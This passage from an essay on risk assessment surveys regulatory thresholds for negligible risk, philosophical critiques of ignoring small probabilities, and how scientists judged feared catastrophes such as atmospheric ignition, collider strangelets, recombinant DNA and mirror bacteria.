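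The table shows some common thresholds. The range for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) comes from *Residual Levels of Mercury, Cadmium, Lead and Arsenic*, a study of Adriatic seafood.

| Threshold | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, carcinogenic animal drugs | 1 in 1 million | One person gets cancer | Lifetime |
| EPA, acceptable range | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | One person gets cancer | Lifetime |
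| UK nuclear power, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | One member of the public dies | Year |
| UK nuclear power, highest tolerable | 1 in 10,000 | One member of the public dies | Year |
| Airliner design | 1 in 1 billion | One type of catastrophic failure occurs | Flight-hour |
| 100-year flood | 1 in 100 | Water reaches a given height at one place | Year |
| 475-year earthquake | 1 in 475 | Shaking reaches a given strength at one place | Year |

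Of these figures, only the lower British limit marks the level below which regulators would usually leave a risk alone. Operators must reduce risks between the two British limits as far as is reasonably practicable, and a risk above the higher limit is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Engineers use the flood and earthquake figures to decide what a building must withstand.

The thresholds also cover different periods. Someone who faces a one-in-a-million risk every year for 70 years has a total risk of about 1 in 14,000, which is 70 times the FDA's lifetime figure. At the higher British limit, the total would be about 1 in 140. A 100-year flood has a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage, and the 475-year earthquake has a 10% chance within 50 years.

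Even if the cancer and flood figures covered the same period, the events would not be equivalent. Many people survive cancer, and most survive a flood. The cancer figures are also usually cautious upper estimates, so the true risk may be much lower. Engineers, by contrast, estimate flood frequencies from river records.

Aviation's figure is lower than the others partly because it covers so little: one type of failure during one hour of flight. Regulators derived it from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. To keep new aircraft at least as safe, regulators allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and divided the allowance equally among them:

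1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

This avoids the problem Stefánsson identified with the two farm chemicals, where each risk is acceptable by itself but the total is not. It works because engineers can list the ways an aircraft may fail. Food regulators cannot list every future additive, and *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* notes that the FDA compensates by using stricter levels than those proposed for radiation, which has far fewer sources.

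### The risk to one person and the risk to everyone

A limit on the risk to each person doesn't account for how many people face that risk. In an example from *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, each of 1,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a hazard each year, so one death is expected every thousand years. If all 230 million people then living in the United States faced the same risk, 230 deaths would be expected each year. Preventing those deaths justifies much more effort, but a rule based only on individual risk treats the two situations alike.

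For this reason, Ricci, Cox and Baram (1987), in *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*, argue that regulators need to consider both individual and population risk when setting a threshold. Turner similarly asks whether the 1996 pesticide law permits 250, 500 or more cancers for each pesticide.

The difference is greatest for a danger that threatens everyone. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that humanity goes extinct. Each person's own risk of dying this way is also one in a million a year, which British nuclear regulators would call broadly acceptable. But with 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

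8,200,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,200 a year.

At 10 million dollars per life, removing a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing everyone on Earth would be worth up to 82 billion dollars a year, without counting future generations. A regulator who wanted to allow no more than one expected death a year would have to set the annual threshold at 1 in 8.2 billion.

Regulators can also learn more from experience about frequent harms than about rare catastrophes. If a hazard kills about 230 people every year, regulators may be able to detect the deaths and tighten the rules. The 8,200 deaths are an average over a very long period, and in almost every year nobody would die. If the true risk were ten times higher, the record would probably look the same until the catastrophe happened.

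### What a threshold needs

To use any of these thresholds, somebody has to estimate the probability of harm. Toxicologists have data on tumors in animals given known doses, and reason to expect that lower doses cause fewer tumors. Aircraft engineers can test parts to failure and work out how those failures would combine.

The estimates can be poor even with such data. Rodricks recalls that several statistical models fitted the results of animal tests equally well but gave widely different estimates of the risk at the doses people receive. Critics concluded that the method was useless. Rodricks thought their criticisms were largely correct but the alternatives were worse.

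For a technology that nobody has built, most of this information is missing. There are no doses to measure or parts to test, and people may disagree about which existing technologies belong in the reference class. Engineers may be able to describe a mechanism, as they did for grey goo, but describing the steps does not show how likely each one is. Waiting for a record would not help either, because by Mantel and Bryan's formula it would take about 4.6 million years without a catastrophe to show with 99% assurance that the yearly risk was below one in a million.

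Existing technologies can present some of the same difficulties when they change quickly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about the most advanced AI systems. Developers and governments have proposed their own thresholds for these systems.

Dismissing a speculative danger because its probability is surely below one in a million requires evidence, just as putting it at 1 in 100 does. In the cosmetic dyes case, the D.C. Circuit observed that the threshold had not saved the FDA any work, since the agency had needed elaborate animal tests and a full risk assessment to establish that the risks were trivial.

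When nobody can make a credible estimate, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A new food additive stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, whereas a workplace chemical stays in use unless OSHA shows that it poses a significant risk. Most new technologies need no approval before people start using them, so, like the workplace chemical, they stay in use when there is no evidence of risk.

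## Can any cutoff for small probabilities be defended?

Regulators apply their cutoffs to particular kinds of hazard, but some philosophers defend a rule for every decision, on which any probability below a certain level should be treated as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues for applying this rule however good or bad the outcome is. Philosophers call the rule Nicolausian discounting, after the 18th-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Nicholas Smith defended a weaker view in 2014, on which rational people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities but don't have to.

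A person applying the rule ignores every outcome with a probability below the cutoff, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the expected value as usual. Bernoulli's own puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, shows the effect. A casino flips a fair coin until it lands on heads, and pays 2ⁿ dollars if that takes *n* flips. There is a 1/2 chance of 2 dollars, a 1/4 chance of 4 dollars, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although few people would pay even 100 dollars to play. With a cutoff of one in a million, only games that end within 19 flips count, and the expected value is about 19 dollars.

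A cutoff would also defeat Pascal's mugger, because promising more doesn't help him once his probability is treated as zero. It would also help in a case from Kosonen, where Satan offers to flip a coin every fifty years. Heads brings an enormous number of happy planets into existence, and tails brings fifty years of agony to everyone on Earth. The chance of ever getting heads, in 20 million flips, is 1 in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If value has no limit, Satan can always promise enough planets to make the offer worth accepting, unless a cutoff lets humanity treat that chance as zero and refuse.

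However, a cutoff offers no protection against probabilities just above it. Someone with a cutoff of one in a million would still give up almost anything for a two-in-a-million chance of 10⁵² happy lives.

### Splitting a risk into pieces

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe. That is ten times a cutoff of 1 in a million, so the analysis includes it. An analyst then splits the catastrophe into twenty equally likely ways it could begin, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. The cutoff now excludes all twenty, although the total risk is the same.

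In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) imagines that he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and that 1 in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, he must take the risk of asbestos into account, but he may ignore the risk of blue asbestos and the risk of brown asbestos, which are 1 in 20,000 each.

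More detail makes the problem worse. If he distinguishes outcomes by the exact amount and composition of the dust, there may be millions of them, each below the cutoff. The rule then excludes every outcome, including those in which the drilling goes well, and leaves nothing to calculate with. One could instead ignore outcomes much less likely than some other outcome on the list, but if millions of outcomes are about equally likely, that version ignores none of them.

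A more natural reply is to merge outcomes that do the same harm, which works for the asbestos case. Catastrophes are harder to merge because they differ in how many people they kill and how well the survivors recover. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and that decision can determine whether the danger's probability is above the cutoff.

### Ignored risks add up

If a thousand separate technologies each had a 0.9 in a million chance of causing a global catastrophe, the rule would exclude each one from consideration, even though their combined risk would be about 1 in 1,100.

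Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this problem into a dilemma. They start from the premise that a sensible cutoff has to depend on how many people face the risk. If 10²⁰ people each faced a 1 in a trillion lifetime risk of death, about 100 million of them would die, yet Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a risk this small is negligible.

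That raises the question of which people to count. Imagine 10,000 towns with 1,000 residents each, and a chemical that gives every resident a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The chance that anybody dies in a given town is only 0.1%, so each council might apply the rule and ignore the chemical. If they all do, they will together have ignored a chemical that is expected to kill ten people and is practically certain to kill at least one.

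The alternative is to apply the rule to everyone at once. As with the two farm chemicals, a regulator would then have to consider every future chemical, so the rule would save no work. If decision-makers may choose between the local and the global view, they can get whichever answer they prefer.

Dividing time into short periods hides a danger that would kill everyone. A risk of 1 in 20,000 per century is about 1 in 2 million per year, so an official who reviews it annually could ignore it every year. Dividing people into towns does not hide such a danger, because each town still faces the full probability.

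### When one option is never worse

Lundgren and Stefánsson's other main objection needs only two options and three possible states of the world. Higher numbers are better.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If State 3 is improbable enough to ignore, A and B are equally good under the rule. But A is better than B in State 3 and never worse, so by dominance anyone should prefer A.

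In their example, a risk analyst has to rank paints for a playground by their health risks alone. One paint contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition, and another is harmless but otherwise identical. State 3 is the possibility that a child with the condition comes to play. If that is unlikely enough, the rule requires the analyst to report that the paints are equally safe. It would also let people skip a precaution that has no downside.

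In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) notes that people who exclude an outcome as too improbable stop caring how unlikely it is or how bad it would be. If their cutoff were one in a million, they would see no value in a program that lowered the risk of extinction from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2 billion. They would also turn down any bet on an excluded outcome, even a one-cent ticket with a 1 in 2 million chance of winning a billion dollars.

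### Thresholds for knowledge and trimmed tails

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as useful in practice. They observe that the debate has mostly relied on probabilistic ideas of risk, and also consider approaches based on uncertainty. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, reply by clarifying their dilemma.

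A knowledge threshold would let people ignore a small probability only if they know enough to trust it. It closely resembles the confidence threshold that Carter and Peterson criticized. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that their objections apply to a cutoff set for any level of confidence. The playground example works just as well if the analyst is certain of the probabilities.

A knowledge threshold would at least stop people from dismissing a new technology based on a guess. But it would also weaken the defense against Pascalian arguments, many of which concern outcomes nobody knows much about.

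Alexander Pruss has proposed trimming only the tails of the distribution. One way to do this is to rank an option's outcomes from worst to best, then remove the worst one-in-a-million slice of probability and the best one-in-a-million slice. This solves the problem of splitting, because the amount removed doesn't depend on how many scenarios the analyst lists. The twenty scenarios from the earlier example together occupy the worst 10 in a million, so trimming removes 1 in a million and leaves 9 in a million.

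Unfortunately, catastrophes are in the worst tail. Suppose a project has a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction and a separate 1 in 2 million chance of killing a billion people. Trimming removes the extinction and counts the smaller disaster in full, although the extinction is both worse and more likely. Small risks from separate decisions also still add up. Kosonen examined several versions of discounting, including this one, and found that people who discount small probabilities face a serious problem with "money pumps", series of choices that lead to a sure loss.

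### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Martin Smith argues that probability is the wrong basis for deciding which risks to ignore. Suppose somebody puts one bullet in one of a huge number of revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at an innocent person. With enough revolvers, the chance of a death is lower than the chance of a fatal accident on a short drive to the pharmacy. Most people would make that drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, but they would not put anyone through the revolver gamble for the same benefit, however many revolvers there were.

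Smith argues that a death on the drive would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation, such as the brakes failing or the driver losing consciousness. The loaded chamber coming up would need no such explanation, because it was as likely to come up as any other. He therefore suggests that people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, but should weight the rest by their probabilities.

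In Smith's theory, each outcome has a degree of abnormality, *ab*, which is 0 for a perfectly normal outcome and rises with the amount of explanation needed. For two outcomes *X* and *Y*,

*ab*(*X* or *Y*) = the smaller of *ab*(*X*) and *ab*(*Y*).

"Blue or brown asbestos" is thus exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two types. If the combined possibility is too normal to ignore, so is at least one of the types, which means that splitting a danger into types can't justify ignoring all of it.

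But the same formula causes a problem when many things could go wrong. Smith imagines a damaged building whose roof will fall if any of its 20 supports fails. If each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of falling. But if each failure would be abnormal, then by the formula the roof's fall is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support, so the residents might be allowed to ignore it. Smith leaves this problem open, but points out that a probability cutoff does no better, because one can divide the collapse into many improbable scenarios. Still, accidents in reactors and aircraft often have this structure, and engineers can't ignore them.

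Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections that Lundgren and Stefánsson raised to the theory. The first is that it also violates dominance. Smith says one could accept this, since a person who is permitted to ignore State 3 may also treat A and B as equal. He also suggests avoiding the violation by using ordinary expected value to break ties between options that are equal once the abnormal outcomes are left out.

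The repair works for the playground paints only if they are exactly equal in every other way. If the harmless paint costs one cent more, there is no tie, and the theory allows the analyst's employer to buy the other paint to save the cent. It would also allow this if the ignored outcome were a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone alive, which is an expected loss of 41 billion dollars at 10 million dollars per life. Smith's theory never requires anyone to ignore such an outcome, because people may always use ordinary expected value instead, but it's hard to see why ignoring it should be reasonable.

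Their second objection is that some diseases are abnormal but cheap to treat, so people should not ignore them. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when booking a trip. After a tick bite, the disease would need much less explanation, so the traveler may have to consider it.

The third objection concerns severe dangers, such as very high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith answers that a low average level does not by itself make a high level abnormal. If a builder had tested the materials and found them safe, a high level would need explaining, and the builder might then be entitled to ignore that possibility.

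Smith accepts that people may sometimes ignore an extremely severe outcome. Suppose the route to one grocery store passes some diplomatic buildings. A driver might hit an important envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and so trigger a nuclear war. If the driver counts this possibility, it could outweigh distance and prices, which should decide the choice.

Smith's theory gives sensible answers about a drive to the grocery store because everyone knows what normally happens on one. A technology that nobody has built has no normal course of events. Its critics can say that a disaster would need no special explanation, because nobody has tested the safeguards, and its supporters can answer that it would, because new technologies hardly ever kill billions of people. The theory does not settle who is right.

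### Does a cutoff save enough work?

Adler asks in *Why De Minimis?* whether any moral theory supports cutoffs. He begins with decision-makers who have unlimited time and mental ability. If they want to maximize expected welfare, the value they assign to an action is

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *W*,

where *p* is the probability of some outcome, *V* is the expected welfare if it happens and *W* is the expected welfare if it doesn't. As *p* falls, the outcome gets steadily less weight, but there is no point at which it should suddenly get none.

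Adler thinks theories based on rights should compare risks with benefits rather than use a cutoff, though they might seem more compatible with cutoffs because a tiny risk may not wrong anybody. In his example, a factory saves 70 million dollars a year by using a dirty process that causes ten extra deaths and exposes some people to a risk of 1 in 10,000. At 6 million dollars per life, the deaths amount to 60 million dollars. Anyone who believes in a right not to be put at risk will object, because they will want the benefits to exceed the harm by much more than that. If the savings and the risks were both a hundred times smaller, the ratio would be the same, so they would still object even though nobody's risk would exceed one in a million.

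Adler considers the most promising defense of cutoffs to be that real officials have limited time. Quickly screening out small risks may save more in analysis than it loses in bad decisions. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention a related argument, from a 1986 paper by J. Mumpower, that ignoring tiny risks may lead to the same decisions as a full cost-benefit analysis if those risks cost much more to remove than larger ones.

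However, saving work isn't enough to justify a rule, because tossing a coin would save even more. Officials would have to know which cutoffs save enough work to make up for the mistakes they cause, and finding out by full analysis would require the calculations that the cutoff was meant to spare them. Adler concludes that some cutoffs are probably justified but that nobody has a good method for telling which. He also doubts that cutoffs keep officials honest, since checking a risk assessment is much harder than checking whether a car is going 55 miles per hour.

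A probability cutoff therefore fails as a principle of rational choice. But rejecting it leaves the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging unsolved. Lundgren and Stefánsson set such cases aside, partly because some of them involve infinite sequences with little practical relevance.

Cutoffs are easier to defend as office rules for harms that are limited in size and similar to one another, such as those from food packaging, if somebody keeps track of the total. For catastrophes, the probability at which an office should stop looking depends heavily on the size of the loss. Suppose that studying a danger costs 1 million dollars and each life is valued at 10 million dollars. If the danger could kill at most 100 people, the study cannot pay for itself when the probability is below 1 in 1,000. If it could kill everyone alive, that cutoff falls to 1 in 82 billion.

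No office can tell whether an unprecedented danger has a probability of 1 in 82 billion or 1 in 8 million, so a lower cutoff for catastrophes would be of little use in practice. An office can still reject a warning that comes with no evidence for the danger, or no reason to think the proposed action would reduce it. Calling the probability "tiny" is not an adequate reply to a warning that comes with both.

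## How have scientists judged feared catastrophes that had no precedent?

Several times, physicists have had to judge whether an experiment might destroy all life on Earth. They had no past disasters to count, so they relied on theory and on what the Moon and stars had already survived. Biologists who feared disasters in their own field persuaded colleagues to hold back without calculating a probability.

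### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them was Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. He recalled in an interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Edward Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the explosion started this reaction, the heat might spread it through the entire atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely".

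The first atomic test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that it compares the rate at which fusion heats the air with the rate at which X-rays carry energy away. Fast electrons in the hot air give off these X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. A fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays remove it.

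Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that met could react, despite the electrical repulsion between them. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, but a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

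The report left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Bethe said in 1991 that by the time of the Trinity test he had been completely certain that the air would not ignite. Wiescher and Langanke think nobody could have ruled ignition out without measurements.

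Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the measurements in the early 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the data mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the fear in a magazine article, and the government asked Livermore, a weapons laboratory, to check again. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, described Livermore's simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air far more reactive than real air. Fusion died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Fusion also did not spread in a simulated sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily there. Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible".

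### Compton's three in a million

The best-known probability from this episode comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, not from any of these calculations. In it, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", but calculation "proved the figures slightly less". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

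Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report that could have produced such a figure. He still thinks Compton probably gave it to Buck, since Compton apparently never corrected her. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested to Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

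The figure is therefore a second-hand report, published 14 years after the test. At most it shows how much risk Compton would have accepted, and it is poor evidence that the physicists ever thought the risk was that high. Dudley nevertheless repeated it in 1975, and Horgan's article changes it to one in three million.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

The fears about particle colliders led physicists to publish actual numbers. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes heavy nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started up in 2000, some people worried that it might create a black hole or make empty space collapse into a more stable state that would destroy all ordinary matter. The safety studies paid most attention to "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that contain a type of quark not found in ordinary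 nuclei. Kent lists what would have to be true for strangelets to destroy the Earth:

1. Matter of this kind can be stable.
2. Negatively charged clumps of it can also be stable.
3. RHIC can produce them.
4. A clump can survive the collisions that slow it down in surrounding matter.
5. It then absorbs nuclei and grows until it has consumed the planet.

Physicists had theoretical reasons to reject the first three conditions, but they also wanted evidence that relied less on theory. They found it in cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly arrive from space. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions much like those at RHIC.

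One weakness of the comparison is that a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed and might pass through the Moon without reacting, whereas one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be slow enough to be dangerous. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets made in these collisions, which would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. Astronomers would then see more exploding stars than they do. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that the risk of RHIC destroying the Earth during its planned ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million.

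Another team, Wit Busza and colleagues, derived bounds from the survival of the Moon. The table gives both teams' bounds for a ten-year run, with the expected number of deaths in a world of 6 billion people if the risk equaled the bound.

| Basis of the bound | Highest risk allowed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
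| The Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their main result "safe and stringent". Kent replied that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent recalled in 2026 that colleagues had resisted even the basic point that a disaster's size matters as well as its probability.

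Kent also compared the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, which tolerated about a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill five people. That is five millionths of an expected death per year. To keep the expected deaths from a collider equally low, the annual risk would have to be below

0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵.

Counting future generations would make the limit about ten million times stricter. Kent accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser limit, because physics research has benefits. But anyone using one would have to argue that the risk was worth taking, which is different from calling it negligible.

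Some of the original reassurances were wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at the highest risk their bound allowed, 2 in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%. Busza and colleagues at first described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it, and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent believed the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original version.

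The survival of the Moon also proves less than one might think. If cosmic rays were expected to produce *n* dangerous strangelets over the Moon's lifetime, the chance that it would have survived is

*e*⁻ⁿ.

The published bounds assume that *n* is 1, which gives the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk that high. To rule out a level of risk with 95% confidence, *n* would have to be about 3, so the bounds would be about three times as high.

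None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. Kent stressed that a bound is the highest risk the evidence allows, and that the actual risk may be zero. His test is whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound. If they wouldn't, the bound is not enough by itself, and the case for safety has to rest on theory. Busza and colleagues considered the theoretical arguments sufficient, and Kent didn't try to assess them.

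### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if planets were often destroyed, all observers would live on the ones that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year.

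The correction was reassuring, but the experts had missed the gap. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why such oversights matter so much when the calculated risk is tiny. A safety report gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. As with the expert's estimate for the food additive, the full probability includes the case in which the argument fails:

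P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. Even if there is one, a disaster remains unlikely, so we put its probability in that case at 1 in 1,000 as well. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

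or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the result. For a calculated risk of 10%, by contrast, the same doubts would make almost no difference.

One way to estimate the chance of a flaw is to look at how often similar work turns out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Physics, however, may be less prone to error than medicine.

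Another method is to go through the argument step by step. The paper by Dar and colleagues needs about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

Ord and colleagues also distinguish mistakes in the calculation from mistakes in the model or in the underlying theory. Los Alamos relied on a faulty model in 1954, eight years after its report on igniting the atmosphere. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a faulty theory, since nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

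The other number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate because there is no error rate to draw on. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. As a rough estimate, if the safety argument failed and each of the five strangelet conditions then had a 1 in 10 chance of being true, given the ones before it, the risk would be 1 in 100,000. Multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, that adds 1 in 100 million to the total risk. If each condition had a 1 in 2 chance instead, the addition would be about 1 in 32,000. Two guesses that both seem reasonable can therefore give results that differ by a factor of about 3,000.

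The two numbers also have to use the same definition of a flaw. Many errors, such as a misprint or a poor choice of units in a minor step, leave the conclusion intact. Someone who counts all of these as flaws will get a high chance of a flaw, but should then assign a much lower risk of disaster given a flaw. Taking the first number from general retraction rates and the second from the worst kind of failure would exaggerate the danger.

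One objection to the formula is that it might rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer, much as Hansson does, that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion was right, the combined estimate would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

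The best remedy for a doubtful argument is a second argument that doesn't depend on it. A 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine near Geneva. Its argument has three layers:

- Several physical theories predict that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays should keep their electric charge, which would make them stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Both have survived.
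- If black holes were stable and also lost their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each of three independent arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be only one in a billion. But these three share some physics, so a mistake about gravity, for example, might weaken more than one.

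Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No one can be that sure an argument contains no mistake, so the figure can only be the risk assuming the physics is right.

Ord and colleagues thought the LHC needed further analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, and the chance of a serious flaw was 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster if there was a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low. A physicist could reply that the list of unlikely conditions is such an argument. The LHC started up in 2008 without the extra analysis. The Earth's survival since then rules out only a fairly high risk, so it does not settle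 who was right.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and expose them to the tumor virus's genes. Nobody could say how likely this was, and Berg postponed the experiment.

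In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the suspected danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

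The scientists had no probability to cite, so they relied on other reasons for restraint. They could name the virus, the bacterium and the route by which people might be exposed. The harm might also be permanent, because bacteria multiply. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who thought the guidelines too weak, warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life". A seven-month pause was also a minor setback compared with an epidemic of cancer.

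The precautions also gave researchers time to test the fear. In 1979 a team at the National Institutes of Health reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The agency relaxed its rules as such evidence accumulated. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But the signers did not have those results in 1974, and the pause was short enough to be worth accepting in order to find out.

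### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules have two possible forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists thought building one would take at least another decade.

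A technical report of about 300 pages, published with the warning, explains the danger. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and immune cells use enzymes to cut up bacterial proteins so that other cells can identify them. These enzymes would hardly work on mirror proteins, so mirror bacteria might multiply in the body with little resistance. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

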